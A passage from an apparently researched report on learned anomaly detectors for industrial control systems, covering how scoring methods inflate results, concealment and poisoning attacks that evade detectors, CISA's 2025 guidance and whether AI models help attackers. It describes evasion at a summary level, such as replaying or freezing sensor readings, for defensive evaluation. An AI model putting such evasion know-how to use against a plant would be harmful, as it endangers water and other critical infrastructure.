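It flags large readings. Only two of the seven trained detectors beat it on SWaT, by at most 0.021 in F1, and only GDN beat it on WADI. A high F1 on these recordings is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned how the plant works, which helps explain why several detectors that scored well accepted readings that made no physical sense.

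But scoring each reading separately can be too harsh. Kim and colleagues found stretches of SWaT's attack data that looked more like normal operation than like the other attacks, and a detector that doesn't flag them gets a lower score. Their compromise gives credit for a whole attack only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of it. When they averaged F1 over all percentages from 0 to 100, a trained network scored 0.88 and random scores got 0.41.

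*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a version that gives credit only if the detector raises a flag soon after the attack begins. This suits a plant with a known deadline, such as the time a tank takes to overflow. When one warning per attack is enough, the same paper recommends a composite score that combines the share of attacks detected with the precision of the individual flags. The detector in the ten-minute example would score about 0.17, which is much fairer because ten of its 11 flags were false.

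The better measures that have replaced point adjustment still depend on honest reporting. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them on six datasets, not including SWaT or WADI. A random detector given one attempt rarely came close to the best real detector. Keeping the best of several random attempts raised scores steeply on some measures, and one measure became unreliable after only three attempts. A team that tries dozens of settings and publishes the best score could produce a similar effect without meaning to.

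Point adjustment would also hide the failures in the concealment experiments. Erba and colleagues calculated recall from individual readings. If an alarm sounds for the first 14% of every attack and then stops because the concealment takes effect, recall is 0.14 by their method and 1.00 with point adjustment. Buyers should therefore ask how a vendor calculated its score before comparing it with these results.

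### Evidence from operating sites

None of the eight cases includes a false-alarm rate from an operating site. The closest figure comes from the live test on the WADI testbed, which produced two false alarms in seven hours, a rate of about seven a day.

Some researchers have used data from real sites. Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, cited by Erba and colleagues, tested a detector on data from two water treatment plants. Giannubilo and colleagues used real river levels with synthetic attacks. Such recordings are useful for measuring false alarms and drift, but they can't show how many real attacks a detector would catch unless someone attacked the site during the recording.

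Companies already sell learned detectors for industrial control systems, as Zizzo and colleagues note, so some plants must have alarm logs that would fill part of this gap. The most useful figures for a buyer would be the number of alarms per week at a similar plant, the share caused by real problems, and the time staff spent on the rest.

If a plant were attacked once in ten years and its detector raised one false alarm a day, staff would investigate about 3,650 false alarms for each real attack. At one false alarm a month, they would still investigate 120. Researchers who work with recordings of frequent attacks have little reason to study how operators' attention changes over several years.

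A working plant usually has more varied equipment, staff who notice odd noises and a process that reacts to false readings, all of which make an attack harder than in most of the experiments. But it also has more drift and no labeled attacks for tuning thresholds, so its detector probably starts with lower recall or a higher false-alarm rate than the published one. Because of these differences, the experiments are good evidence that particular weaknesses exist but not of how often an attacker would succeed in a working plant.

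The eight cases also include no incident in which someone deliberately fooled a learned detector at a working plant. This is only weak evidence that such evasion is rare, because a successful evasion leaves no alarm to investigate and operators rarely publish details of attacks.

Stuxnet shows that attackers outside the laboratory falsify sensor readings to conceal physical damage. According to a chapter in a volume from the Project on Nuclear Issues, centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant began breaking at unusually high rates in late 2009 and 2010, and it became clear only later that these were not ordinary mechanical failures. The case doesn't show how a learned detector would have performed, but it suggests that maintenance records are worth checking against sensor data, because the false readings could not hide the broken machines.

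### What government agencies ask of operators

CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The guidance is voluntary and covers all uses of machine learning in operational technology, from predicting equipment failures to detecting attacks.

CISA first asks operators to consider whether an established tool without AI would meet their needs. If they choose AI, they should test it on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems that are not in production, and only then in the plant. They should also decide in advance how badly the system has to perform before they switch back to one without AI. These steps would have exposed some of the failures in the eight cases, such as a detector that flags most normal readings after a few months of drift.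 They would not reveal that attackers could hide an attack from the detector unless the tests included falsified readings. However, CISA also recommends regular tests by people acting as attackers, and threat models that cover altered inputs and poisoned data.

The agencies warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error. They ask operators to learn how often the system raises false alarms and compare that with how often real events occur, as in the ten-year example, but they don't set a limit on false alarms. Their fictional example of a system that predicts generator failures has precise percentage targets for downtime and maintenance costs, but only requires false alarms to be "rare".

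The guidance also recommends that staff keep their manual skills and check AI output against other evidence, including vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. This is probably the most useful advice against concealment, because an attacker who can falsify every reading on the network still can't change what a technician sees when looking into the tank.

The agencies recommend that operators keep updating their models with new plant data to reduce errors, and that they protect that data from poisoning. The first recommendation makes the second harder to follow, and the retraining experiments show the danger of updating a model on poisoned data. CISA also advises validating models in simulated environments before deployment, but this helps only if the validation includes attacks.

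The agencies also warn that collecting plant data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted damage. The black-box concealment experiments support this concern. On WADI, 16 hours of normal readings were enough for the attacker to reduce the detector's recall substantially. Protecting the historian therefore makes sense, but a plant can't assume an intruder would need years of records.

### The expertise an attacker needs

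Attacks on industrial control systems have traditionally required rare skills. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Cary and Cebul (2020) attribute this to the systems' unusual structure, proprietary protocols and mix of office and industrial technology. They predicted that using machine learning to model an industrial process would help advanced attackers fail less often but would not help less skilled ones.

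That prediction is less reliable in 2026, because the strongest AI models can now find and exploit software flaws and do long programming tasks with little help. Many of the methods in the eight cases mainly require programming once the attacker has the data. A language model that can write checks for a water network, as in *PIA*, could also help an attacker understand the plant.

But the experiments assumed that attackers had more than hacking ability. Zizzo and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model of the plant is a significant requirement for their attacker. Kravchik and colleagues needed many runs of a simulator to poison a detector on a process that reacted. An AI model would still need access to the plant's readings, control over the right sensors and some way to learn how the equipment responds, and a mistake on the live process could raise the alarm. None of the eight cases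 tested a novice working with a current AI model, so the size of the change is unknown.

Attackers do not need expertise about the detector to replay recorded readings or freeze them. A plant that relies on such expertise being rare therefore has little protection against these attacks, regardless of what AI models can do.
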